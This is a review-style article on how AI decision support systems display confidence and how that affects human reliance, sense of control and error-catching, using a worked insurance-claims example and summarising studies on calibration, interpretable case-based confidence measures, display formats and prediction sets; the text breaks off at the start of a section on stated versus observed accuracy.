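# Confidence Measures, Perceived Performance and Human Control over AI Advice

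## What do confidence, performance, agency and oversight mean in AI-advised decisions?

A decision support system recommends a decision, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. Hospitals use such systems to look for bleeding in head scans, and banks use them to assess loan applications. Many of these systems show each recommendation with an estimate of how likely it is to be correct. A confidence measure is the method that produces this estimate, often by taking the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The displayed confidence is what the user sees of the estimate, which may be a number, a label, a picture or a phrase.

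Users rarely rely on the confidence display alone. Their decisions also depend on their impression of how often the system is right, which may come from the vendor's brochure or the system's recent mistakes. Whether they keep control of the decision depends on what counts as control. A person can readily follow good advice and feel fully in charge, yet never catch a bad recommendation. Following correct advice, feeling in control and catching errors are therefore separate outcomes, and a display that improves one may not improve the others.

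An invented example helps to keep the concepts apart. An insurer's system recommends paying or refusing each of 1,000 claims, and a reviewer has the last word. The system is right on 900 claims. It displays only two levels of confidence:

| Displayed confidence | Claims | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

### Calibration and discrimination

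Calibration is how closely displayed confidence matches how often advice at that level is correct. The insurer's system is exactly calibrated because its advice is correct in 760 of the 800 cases (95%) where it displays 95% confidence, and in 140 of the 200 cases (70%) where it displays 70%.

A display that showed 90% on every claim would also be perfectly calibrated, since the system is right on 900 of the 1,000 claims. But it would lack discrimination, the separation of correct from incorrect advice. If the reviewer had time to open only 200 files, she would have to pick them at random and would find about 20 errors. With the original display, she could open the 200 claims marked 70%, which contain 60 errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, using a constant score of 0.6 on answers that are right 60% of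 the time.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of forecasts by language models, explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect prediction drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets that are won. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the insurer, the correct recommendation has the higher confidence in 51% of such pairs, and the two tie in 43%. Counting a tie as half a win gives the insurer an AUROC of about 0.72 and the constant display 0.5.

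An AUROC of 0.72 is realistic. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results for language models answering factual questions and found most values between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated withholding doubtful answers to reduce errors. With good calibration, an AUROC of 0.71 and a starting error rate of 25%, reducing the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. The insurer would lose a smaller share because its system starts with fewer errors. Withholding every recommendation marked 70% would cut its error rate from 10% to 5% and lose 140 of the 900 correct recommendations.

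A model's confidence can discriminate so weakly between its right and wrong answers that displaying it is nearly useless for deciding which cases need a person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small language model, on 1,586 questions that ranged from reading long texts to detecting deception. They adjusted the model's confidence to match its record on a separate set of questions, then used it to choose between the model's answer and a human one. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. One reason was that people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing could have gained little. The other was that the model's confidence was similar for its right and wrong answers.

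The Brier score rewards both properties. It is the average squared gap between the displayed probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The insurer's two-level display scores 0.08 and the constant display 0.09. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) discusses the same contrast in weather forecasting. A forecast that gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but more refined forecasts let people fit their decisions to what they stand to lose.

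Calibration can also fail while discrimination stays intact. Let the insurer's display read 99% where it read 95%, and 90% where it read 70%. The standard summary of the damage is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits to Naeini and colleagues (2015). One sorts the n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions. In the notation of *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025):

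$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc is the fraction of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. For the altered display:

ECE = 0.8 × |0.95 − 0.99| + 0.2 × |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.072

The original display has an ECE of zero. The altered display has the same AUROC as the original, because AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers. The change therefore doesn't affect a reviewer who opens the lowest-confidence files first. But a reviewer who approves recommendations marked 90% without looking is much worse off, because she expects one in ten of them to be wrong and three in ten are. ECE is an average, so it also doesn't show which bins have the largest errors. The altered display's maximum calibration error, which is the error in the worst bin, is 0.20.

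### Four senses of performance

Displayed confidence belongs to one recommendation. Performance belongs to the system over many, and the word covers at least four quantities.

Actual performance is how often the system is right on the cases it handles in use, here 900 in 1,000. Stated performance is the figure the developer reports, normally from held-out data, meaning cases kept out of training. An honestly reported figure can still differ from 90%, for instance because the test claims were simpler than those the system now receives.

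Observed performance is the performance the user sees, which requires outcome feedback (information after a decision on whether the advice was correct). Small samples make it noisy. If the reviewer learns the outcomes of 20 randomly chosen claims, there is about a 13% chance that she sees the system get 16 or fewer right, which is 80% or less. Without feedback, she sees only whether the system agrees with her.

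Perceived performance is how well the user believes the AI performs, overall or on the case at hand. It can change even when the AI's actual accuracy does not. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) fixed a simulated system's accuracy at 80% and had people review three rounds of its output, estimating its accuracy after each round. The estimates fell between the first and third rounds when the system marked faces in photographs, but rose when it sorted textbook passages by subject. The researchers suspect that people remembered obvious mistakes about faces, whereas the text task left more room for opinion because the feedback was about which words mattered most. That explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

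### Reliance and automation bias

Reliance is acting on the advice. Suppose the reviewer leans towards refusing a claim, but pays it after seeing the system recommend payment. She has relied on the recommendation. If it was one of the 100 wrong ones, this is over-reliance. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake. For example, she might see 70% beside a correct recommendation and reverse it because the number looks low.

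Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. In the claims office, a reviewer with this tendency sees 95% and approves the payment without opening the file, which contains a repair invoice dated before the flood. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. The reviewer's approval is an error of commission, but it would have been an error of omission if she had relied on a fraud alarm that failed to go off.

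Over-reliance and automation bias can occur together, but over-reliance is the result of accepting wrong advice, while automation bias is a habit of accepting advice without properly checking it. If the reviewer approves all 760 correct recommendations in the 95% group without reading them, she shows automation bias but not over-reliance, because every approval is correct. If she studies a file for an hour and is still persuaded to accept a wrong recommendation, she shows over-reliance without automation bias.

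Experiments have found that wrong advice can have large effects. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they worked without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and 12 of its last 40 suggestions were wrong, a high error rate, so these figures do not carry over directly to clinics. They also measure how often readers followed wrong suggestions, which is not quite the same as how often they skipped checks.

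Reliance is hard to measure because people can agree with advice without relying on it. If the reviewer had already decided to pay before the system recommended payment, we can't tell from her decision whether the system influenced her. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only where the person's first answer differs from the advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found that people agreed with a simulated adviser in 73% of cases, but those who gave a first answer and then saw contrary advice switched only 35% of the time.

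An overall acceptance rate is not much better as a test of whether people accept too much advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several criteria in use, including whether people accept advice more often than the system is right, and whether they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. A reviewer who accepted 900 of a system's 1,000 recommendations, including all 100 wrong ones, would pass the first test, because her 90% acceptance rate equals the system's accuracy. But she would fail the second, having accepted 100% of the wrong advice and 89% of the right advice, which is about the worst selection possible at that acceptance rate.

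Appropriate reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term, requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. People can do the first without doing the second. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants on average reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

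### Sense of agency, effective control and oversight

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling one's actions and their results. Effective control is the actual ability to change the outcome, whatever the person feels. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) notes that felt control over an automated system can be illusory, and describes an experiment in which players steered a dot on a screen while a computer silently ignored their incorrect commands. When a response delay made the task difficult, players felt more agency with this assistance than when the computer carried out every command, although fewer of their commands took effect. In a flight simulator, by contrast, people's sense of agency fell as the autopilot took over more of the task.

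A reviewer's sense of control can differ from her actual effect on claims. Suppose the reviewer in the claims office sorts her own queue and presses "approve" or "reverse" on every claim, but the payment software has already acted on the recommendations overnight and her reversals go into a log that nobody reads. She feels in control, but all 100 errors stand. In another office, the software chooses which files she sees, she never learns how a claim turned out, and she feels that she decides nothing. But her reversals are binding, and she reverses 40 wrong recommendations, changing the result for 40 claimants.

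In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. European Union law requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems. They hold that intervening takes both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the power to carry it out. For a system that gives advice case by case, oversight mostly means detecting errors and overriding them. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer collects cues, such as valid confidence estimates, until the evidence warrants stepping in.

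Relying on that cue alone limits how many errors a reviewer can catch. If she opens only the 200 claims marked 70%, she can find at most 60 of the 100 errors, however skilled she is. Suppose she reverses 40 of those 60 and, by mistake, 14 of the 140 correct recommendations. The office then gets 926 claims right instead of 900, and she has caught 40% of the system's errors. Whether that is good oversight depends on which errors remain. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and the 40 errors among the claims marked 95% might include those on the most expensive claims.

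People can make better decisions with AI advice without getting better at detecting its errors. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model's confidence was low. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain came mostly from people accepting good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

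### The causal question

Displayed confidence and perceived performance both affect reliance, though not necessarily equally. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) had 1,224 people predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help, and separately varied the model's displayed confidence, stated accuracy and observed accuracy. Among people with a mediocre model who had not yet received feedback, high displayed confidence raised belief in the predictions by 7.2 percentage points. Its effect on how often they switched to the model's answer was small and uncertain (0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.31). A stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% had a slightly more reliable effect on switching (0.17, from 0.01 to 0.34). These two estimates are too close to show which influence was stronger at that stage, though Rechkemmer and Yin report a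 larger role for accuracy once people had learned how the model performed. Each participant saw either only high confidence scores or only low ones, so the experiment does not show whether one reviewer treats a claim marked 95% differently from the next one marked 70%.

Reliance in turn affects how much control people exercise in practice. Pagliari and colleagues describe the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which operators who have moved from doing a task to supervising it have difficulty noticing failures and choosing what to do next. A confidence display, combined with the user's own impression of the system, can direct her attention to the cases that need it or lead her to stop checking. If a displayed confidence of 95% and a month of good results lead the reviewer to leave those files closed, she will not see the 40 errors among them, even though she still has the authority to reverse them.

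## What makes a confidence measure interpretable to its users?

A reviewer who sees 95% beside a recommendation needs some idea of where the number comes from. It may be a model's raw output or based on a count of similar past claims, and the reviewer would check each differently. *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems* (Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2020) proposes a framework for confidence measures that users can understand, which it calls interpretable confidence measures (ICMs).

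### The framework

An ICM should have four properties. It should be accurate, giving high values to correct advice and low values to incorrect advice. It should be predictable, with values that rise steadily as evidence for the advice accumulates and fall as evidence against it does. It should be transparent, meaning that users can understand the algorithm. It should also be explainable, meaning that the system can give reasons for a single value. Transparency and explainability differ because a reviewer may know roughly how a method works without knowing why a particular claim got a low score.

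The framework is designed to achieve all four through case-based reasoning, which means judging a new case by looking up similar old ones. People often reason this way, so van der Waa and colleagues expected them to find it easy to follow. The method has four steps. Suppose the insurer's system has just recommended paying a flood claim.

1. Update. The measure keeps a memory of n past claims, each stored with the decision that turned out to be correct. When a new claim is settled, it enters the memory and the oldest one drops out.
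2. Selection. The measure picks the stored claims that are relevant to the current one, for example the k most similar. Call this set S.
3. Separation. It splits S in two. S⁺ contains the claims where payment was correct, which matches the current advice, and S⁻ contains the rest.
4. Computation. It adds up the weights of the claims in S⁺, subtracts the weights of those in S⁻, and divides by the total weight.

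The formula for the confidence C in the advice on case x is therefore:

$$C(x) = \frac{\sum_{x_i \in S^+} w(x, x_i) - \sum_{x_j \in S^-} w(x, x_j)}{\sum_{x_i \in S} w(x, x_i)}$$

The weight w sets how much each stored case counts. C runs from −1, where all the evidence is against the advice, to 1, where all of it is in favour.

The simplest version, ICM-1, gives every selected case a weight of 1. With k = 8 neighbours, of which 6 support payment, C = (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. Users are likely to read this as 50% support, but six of the eight similar claims, or 75%, support the advice. C is the supporting share minus the opposing share, so the supporting share is (1 + C)/2. A reviewer who doesn't know this will think fairly well-supported advice is as likely to be wrong as right. The explanation template in the 2020 paper makes the misreading more likely, because it inserts C directly into a sentence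 about how confident the system is.

*ICM* (Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) avoided the problem in an earlier version by using a scale from 0 to 1, on which the same claim would score 0.75. The newer scale makes it easy to see when the evidence is against the advice, since C is then negative. But a display could keep the calculation and show the user "6 of 8 similar claims".

### Weighting by distance

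ICM-1 gives nearly identical claims and vaguely similar ones equal weight. Its value also moves in jumps, which fits poorly with the requirement of predictability. If an opposing neighbour replaces a supporting one among the eight, C falls by 0.25, even if the claim has barely changed.

ICM-2 gives cases closer to the current one more weight, following a bell-shaped curve. In the 2018 version, the weight is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the current case and σ sets how quickly the weight declines. ICM-2 sets σ to the distance of the next neighbour outside the selection. ICM-3 sets it to the average distance of the selected neighbours, so σ adapts to how densely cases are packed around the current one.

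Suppose the two opposing claims lie at distance 1 from the current claim, the six supporting ones at distance 3, and the ninth-nearest claim at distance 4. With the 2018 weights, C falls from 0.5 under ICM-1 to 0.40 under ICM-2, where σ is 4, and to 0.23 under ICM-3, where σ is 2.5. The supporting share of the evidence is then 75%, 70% and 61%, respectively. The drop makes sense because the claims most similar to the current one are the opposing ones. But the user can no longer check the value by counting claims, so the smoother measures are somewhat less transparent.

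The choice of distance measure raises the same conflict. Straight-line distance between the features of two claims is simple to explain, but it works badly for photographs because two pictures of the same flooded kitchen may differ in almost every pixel. A neural network can learn a better measure of similarity, but users then have to rely on a second opaque model to decide whether to trust the first. Van der Waa and colleagues recognise this trade-off and leave open how much complexity users will accept.

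Dividing by the total weight also removes most of the information about how similar the neighbours are in absolute terms, a problem that weighting doesn't solve. ICM-1 gives 0.5 whether the eight nearest claims are nearly identical to the current one or just the least dissimilar in the memory. ICM-2 and ICM-3 have much the same weakness, because they widen their curves when the neighbours are far away. A reviewer who sees only the number can't tell that the eight claims are all about burst pipes while hers is about a river, though she might notice if she could open them.

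### Similar cases are not a track record

The confidence measure estimates how often the current advice would have been right in similar past cases. The explanation template describes the advice as having been correct in past cases, which sounds like the system's track record. The formula doesn't calculate that, because the memory contains cases and their correct decisions but not what the system recommended at the time.

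Similar cases can support a recommendation even if the system performed badly on them. Suppose the system recommended refusing all eight of the similar claims. It was then wrong on the six that the insurer should have paid, a success rate of 25%. If the system has since been retrained and now recommends payment, ICM-1 still gives C = 0.5. That value is reasonable as evidence about this recommendation, because six of the eight claims deserved payment, but it is badly misleading as evidence about how well the system handles flood claims.

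The 2018 paper describes its measure as based on the model's past errors, and its notation includes the model's past outputs, but its formula doesn't use them. It compares the current output with the stored correct answers. An ICM is in effect a second, simpler model that makes its own assessment of the case. This can be useful to a reviewer, since a disagreement between the two models is a reason to look more closely, but she would probably think the measure was based on the model's past errors.

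### How other methods arrive at 75%

Most confidence measures were designed to help developers. Van der Waa and colleagues compared the common types on their four properties. Their ratings are judgements based on earlier research, and they did not test them on users.

| Method | Where the value comes from | Accurate | Predictable | Transparent | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | The system's success rate on all cases | No | Yes | Yes | No |
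| Softmax | The model's raw scores, rescaled to add up to 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Platt scaling | A curve fitted to raw scores and known outcomes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Probabilistic models | Probabilities built into the model | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Voting | The share of a model's parts that chose the advice | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Softmax is the usual last step of a neural network that chooses between options. It raises e to the power of each option's raw score and divides each result by their sum. If the insurer's network gives payment a raw score of 1.1 and refusal a score of 0, the results are about 3 and 1, so payment gets 3/4, or 75%. The calculation doesn't check how often the network was right at that score. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and Neerincx (2018), in *The design and validation of an intuitive confidence measure*, warn that networks can learn to be very confident in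 wrong outputs. This is in tension with the "accurate" rating that softmax got two years later.

Platt scaling adds the missing check by fitting an S-shaped curve from raw scores to success rates, using cases with known outcomes. If the curve fits well, a confidence of 75% means that about three in four recommendations with that raw score were right. This makes it the best of these methods for calibration, but a reviewer who asks why her claim got 75% will learn only that its raw score was 1.1.

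A random forest, which combines many decision trees, gives 75% confidence when 75 of its 100 trees vote for payment. That is easy to picture, but the trees all learned from the same past claims, so they are not independent experts and can all make the same mistake. An ICM gives 75% when six of eight similar claims support payment, and the reviewer can at least open and read those claims.

### How accurate are ICMs?

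Van der Waa and colleagues tested ICM-3 on two standard datasets, one for diagnosing heart disease and one for recognising handwritten digits. On each, they trained a support vector machine, a random forest and a small neural network. They compared ICM-3 with each model's own confidence, obtained through Platt scaling, voting and softmax respectively. ICM-3 did equally well on their accuracy score.

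The score is a weak test because it depends only on the sign of C. A case counts as a success if the advice was right and C was zero or higher, or if the advice was wrong and C was below zero, so a C of 0.01 counts the same as a C of 1. If the insurer's system displayed a C of 1 on every claim, it would score 90%, because 90% of its recommendations are right. On the digits data, a constant C of 1 would have scored between 97.3% and 99.3%, the accuracy range of the three models on the test images. On the heart data it would have scored 74% to 78%, and small differences there mean little because there were only 76 test patients.

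A good score therefore shows neither calibration nor discrimination, and it can even hide a failure. The researchers report that ICM-3 scored 87% for a neural network that predicts when a ship will drift off position. In their 2018 paper, a network for this task predicted the amount of drift correctly 96.59% of the time. If the network behind the 87% score was about as accurate, a display that always expressed confidence would have scored almost ten points higher than ICM-3.

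More encouragingly, ICM-3 stayed accurate on both datasets with a memory about a tenth the size of the training data. When the researchers abruptly changed the data in an artificial task, ICM-3's score recovered almost as well as that of a random forest retrained after every case. This would help an office whose claims change with the seasons, provided it learns the correct decisions quickly enough to keep the memory up to date.

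### What users understood, and what they wanted

Van der Waa and colleagues interviewed ship operators to learn whether people find the framework easier to understand. The operators use dynamic positioning, a system that keeps a vessel in place with its thrusters, and a decision support system warns them when the ship is likely to drift. They received plain descriptions of an ICM, Platt scaling and softmax, and explained each one in their own words.

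The operators understood the ICM best but preferred softmax. They said that estimating confidence is difficult in their work, so they expected a good method to be complicated. When they saw explanations of particular predictions, however, they preferred the ICM's because these referred to past examples. Some operators then described an ideal measure that combined the two, since they thought case-based reasoning was too simple on its own.

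The 2018 workshop paper appears to describe the same interviews, and it gives reasons for caution. Only five operators took part, and two saw no use for a confidence value at all because they thought a system should either be right or withhold its prediction. All five believed they had at least a basic grasp of every method, but the interviewer and a machine-learning expert disagreed with them about the two alternatives to the ICM. The reported favourite is also different. Three of the five tended to prefer a second model trained to predict when the first would be right, which most of them mistook for a mixture of the ICM and a probability score.

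In all the accounts, operators preferred a method they understood less well, so asking users what they like may be a poor way to choose a display. An operator who thinks softmax is sophisticated may give its numbers more weight than they deserve and still feel well informed.

Van der Waa and colleagues also surveyed 40 people online about an imaginary self-driving car that advises its driver when to switch on automatic mode. Participants rated both past experience with the car's advice (Z = 3.71, p < 0.001) and predictions about the road ahead (Z = 2.89, p = 0.004) as more important than understanding the algorithm. This is in slight tension with the framework, which makes transparency one of its four requirements, although participants rated all three highly.

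The participants then ranked five ways of presenting the advice. They preferred a general summary of past experience to one that added a specific occasion when the advice had been wrong (Z = 3.34, p = 0.001). The researchers suggest that this may be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, and argue that displays should include the failures anyway. That seems right for a reviewer whose job is to catch errors. But the preference may have a simpler cause, since one anecdote adds little to a summary of years of driving. A summary of past experience also ranked no higher than a description of the present situation, which participants wanted even when the confidence was high.

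The explanations in the survey referred to the car's own past performance, which an ICM's formula doesn't calculate. People liked these explanations, but that is better evidence for showing a track record than for showing similar cases. Neither the interviews nor the survey measured whether people followed correct advice, felt in control or caught errors.

### Percentages and counts

People don't agree on what a confidence percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots and showed them answers marked 85% or 30%. Some took the percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One participant took high confidence to mean that the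 chatbot had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to.

Most of the eight people still preferred percentages to labels such as "high", because percentages seemed more exact. The group was small and young, aged 16 to 29, but the confusion is easy to believe, because a bare percentage doesn't show what it is a percentage of.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent bubble, some form of source information or nothing. Confidence and source indicators had small effects on how people perceived the chatbot, and these disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The small initial effects are the relevant ones for a reviewer, who usually has to decide before she knows whether the answer is correct.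 But the experiment measured perceptions such as trust and perceived accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether the indicators would have helped anyone catch more errors.

A count might make a confidence measure clearer because it can state what the number refers to, as in "Payment was correct for 6 of the 8 most similar claims." Researchers have recommended frequencies over percentages in health care for years. However, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) reports that the evidence on using frequencies in AI advice is inconclusive, citing Cao and colleagues (2024).

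Counts in an ICM also show how much evidence there is, which a percentage leaves out. Six out of eight and 600 out of 800 are both 75%, but if the similar claims were a random sample, six out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%, while 600 out of 800 would narrow it to between 72% and 78%.

### Colours, symbols and highlights

Markus and colleagues compared decimal numbers with traffic lights as ways of showing an AI's confidence. They asked 104 people to answer ten customer emails about Wi-Fi adapters by choosing from eight prepared replies, which the AI ranked by how well they matched. The participants knew that the AI's first choice was right 80% of the time. For two emails, the correct reply was in second place.

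People who saw numbers corrected one of the AI's two errors more often than people who saw traffic lights, but corrected the other less often. For the first email, the AI's wrong first choice scored 0.50 and the correct reply 0.24. The correct reply was chosen by 51 of the 53 people who saw numbers and 43 of the 51 who saw traffic lights. For the second email, the top two scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and 35 of 53 people with numbers chose correctly, compared with 45 of 51 with traffic lights.

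The colours offer a plausible explanation. In the first email, the wrong reply had a yellow light and the correct one had a red light, which may have put people off choosing it. In the second, both were yellow, so people had to compare the replies themselves. The numbers always showed which reply had the higher confidence. If this explanation is right, how well traffic lights work depends heavily on where the designer sets the threshold between yellow and red. Across both emails, people with traffic lights were right 86% of the time and people with numbers 81%, so accuracy was similar overall.

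The AI made two errors, which appeared in a fixed order, so the emails themselves could explain the reversal. The groups also differed significantly on one email where the AI was right, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Every participant saw a confidence display, so the study doesn't show that either format was better than none. Traffic lights didn't make the work feel easier. Reported task load was 31.9 out of 100 with lights and 27.3 with numbers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

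Replacing words with pictures may matter even less. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes experiments in which people saw a forecast risk of 25%, 50% or 75%, together with the forecaster's own confidence, and decided whether to turn something off. Compared with high confidence, low confidence generally made people more likely to turn it off when the risk was 25%, and less likely when it was 50% or 75%. People thus seem to have treated a low-confidence forecast as weaker evidence in either direction. The experiments did not support the prediction that small symbols would change this pattern compared with text labels. The effect of "medium" confidence was inconsistent, so users may not treat a middle category as falling between the other two.

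For longer answers, designers also have to choose which parts to mark as uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on single tokens (words or pieces of words), on relations within the answer, and on the answer as a whole. Token-level marks made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at detecting errors. With relation-level marks, people searched the web less and opened fewer links, though they didn't agree with the AI more often. This drop in checking is troubling for oversight, because detailed uncertainty marks may feel like a substitute for checking even though they come from the same system as the answer.

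Experts can react differently from the public. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), displaying a forecast's uncertainty made users less confident in their decisions. Adding the forecast's past performance didn't significantly improve their confidence or trust, even though respondents to the self-driving survey seemed to want this kind of information. Lower confidence can be appropriate if a planner was too sure of a staffing forecast. But confidence wasn't significantly related to task performance in this study, so we can't tell whether the users who became less confident were the ones who had been overconfident.

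### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by listing several possible answers. This list, called a prediction set, is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method works with almost any model. Van der Waa and colleagues see it as closely related to the ICM because it can also use comparisons between cases.

Suppose an insurer can pay a claim in full, pay part of it, refuse it or refer it for fraud checks. A common way to build the sets uses past claims that the model did not learn from, in this example 99 of them. The insurer scores each past claim as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct decision, then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 0.8. The set for a new claim includes every decision with a score of at most 0.8, which means a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives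 the four decisions probabilities of 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%, in the order above, the set is "pay in full or pay part". If it gives full payment 92%, the set contains only "pay in full".

The size of the set shows how uncertain the model is. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the shape of the data, and *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) notes that it holds for finite samples. But it requires new claims to be like the 99 old ones, so a new type of fraud could break it.

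The guarantee is also easy to misread because it applies to claims on average. If 900 of 1,000 claims are routine and their sets all contain the correct decision, the insurer reaches 90% even if the sets for the other 100 all omit the fraud check those claims needed. A reviewer who assumes that each set has a 90% chance of containing the correct decision would be wrong about all 100 of those claims.

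How much a set of possible answers helps people depends on how they choose from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two simulated decision-makers, an expert who always recognises the correct answer if the set contains it and a guesser who picks from the set at random. If sets of two contain the correct answer 90% of the time, the expert is right in 90% of cases and the guesser in 45%. Longer sets help the expert because they contain the correct answer more often, but they can hurt the guesser by adding wrong options. In tests on plant and animal photographs, where many species are rare, a modified method could raise accuracy on the worst-served species while lowering it only slightly on the best-served ones. Real reviewers are presumably somewhere between the two decision-makers, and closer to the expert on the kinds of claim they know well.

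*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites experiments by Babbar and colleagues in which advice given as a set of labels improved people's accuracy, and *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* adds that the sets did better than advice with a single label. A set of two also requires the reviewer to make part of the decision herself, as two yellow lights did. But advice can also lead someone to go wrong who would have been right alone, which Straitouri and colleagues have analysed as counterfactual harm. A set that omits the correct answer may cause this harm if the reviewer stops considering anything outside it.

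### Explaining why confidence is high or low

A display can also explain a model's confidence by showing what would change it. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that searches for a small change to a case that would move the confidence past a chosen threshold without changing the prediction. In the paper's example, a model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000. If he were a manager, the model would make the same prediction with 30.1% confidence.

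Le and colleagues define confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two options. A confidence of 57.8% therefore means 78.9% against 21.1%, and a confidence of 30.1% means 65% against 35%. Users who take 30.1% as the probability of the chosen option will find it impossible, since a model choosing between two options should give at least 50% to the one it picks. The ICM's 0.5 can be misread in the same way. In both cases, (1 + C)/2 converts the confidence C into the probability of the chosen option.

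Two studies, one about incomes and one about employees leaving a company, tested the explanations on 180 people. A third of the participants saw tables of changed examples, a third saw graphs of how confidence varied with one feature, and a third saw no explanation. For each of ten questions, participants had to pick which of three people the model would be most confident about. Both kinds of explanation clearly improved their answers, and neither was significantly better than the other. Both also raised trust in the model. Participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the higher trust could as easily lead people to accept more wrong advice as more right advice.

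When the job level of employees appeared as a number, many people wrongly assumed that confidence rose with it. This assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 wrong answers to such questions in the table group and 21 of 27 in the graph group. In the income study, where categories had names such as "manager", nobody made this mistake. Graphs helped people to see trends, but many refused to extend a trend beyond the values shown.

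People with tables also tended to look for the nearest example. One participant saw an employee with a daily pay rate of 400 in the explanation and, given a choice of 200, 201 and 247, picked 247 because it was closest. The right answer was 200, because the model's confidence rose as pay fell. This supports the idea behind the ICM that people naturally reason from similar cases, but it also means that examples can mislead when the model works in some other way. Le and colleagues advise caution with examples for numerical features unless the model is case-based. An ICM's own value is case-based, but the advice it accompanies may come from a neural network that never compared the claim with any of the eight examples on the screen.

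## How do people judge how well an AI performs, and what does displayed confidence add?

Even a reviewer who understands exactly how a confidence measure works has to decide how far to believe it. Her opinion of the insurer's system depends on the accuracy the vendor stated, the outcomes she has seen and the confidence score beside each recommendation. These can conflict. For example, the vendor may have promised 90% accuracy, the system may have got only 11 of her last 20 claims right, and the screen may now show 95% confidence.

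### Stated accuracy and observed results

Much of the later research builds on three experiments by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. In the first, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, people made a prediction, saw a machine learning model's prediction and could then change their own. Some knew nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same 40 model predictions, so differences between the groups came from the stated accuracy.

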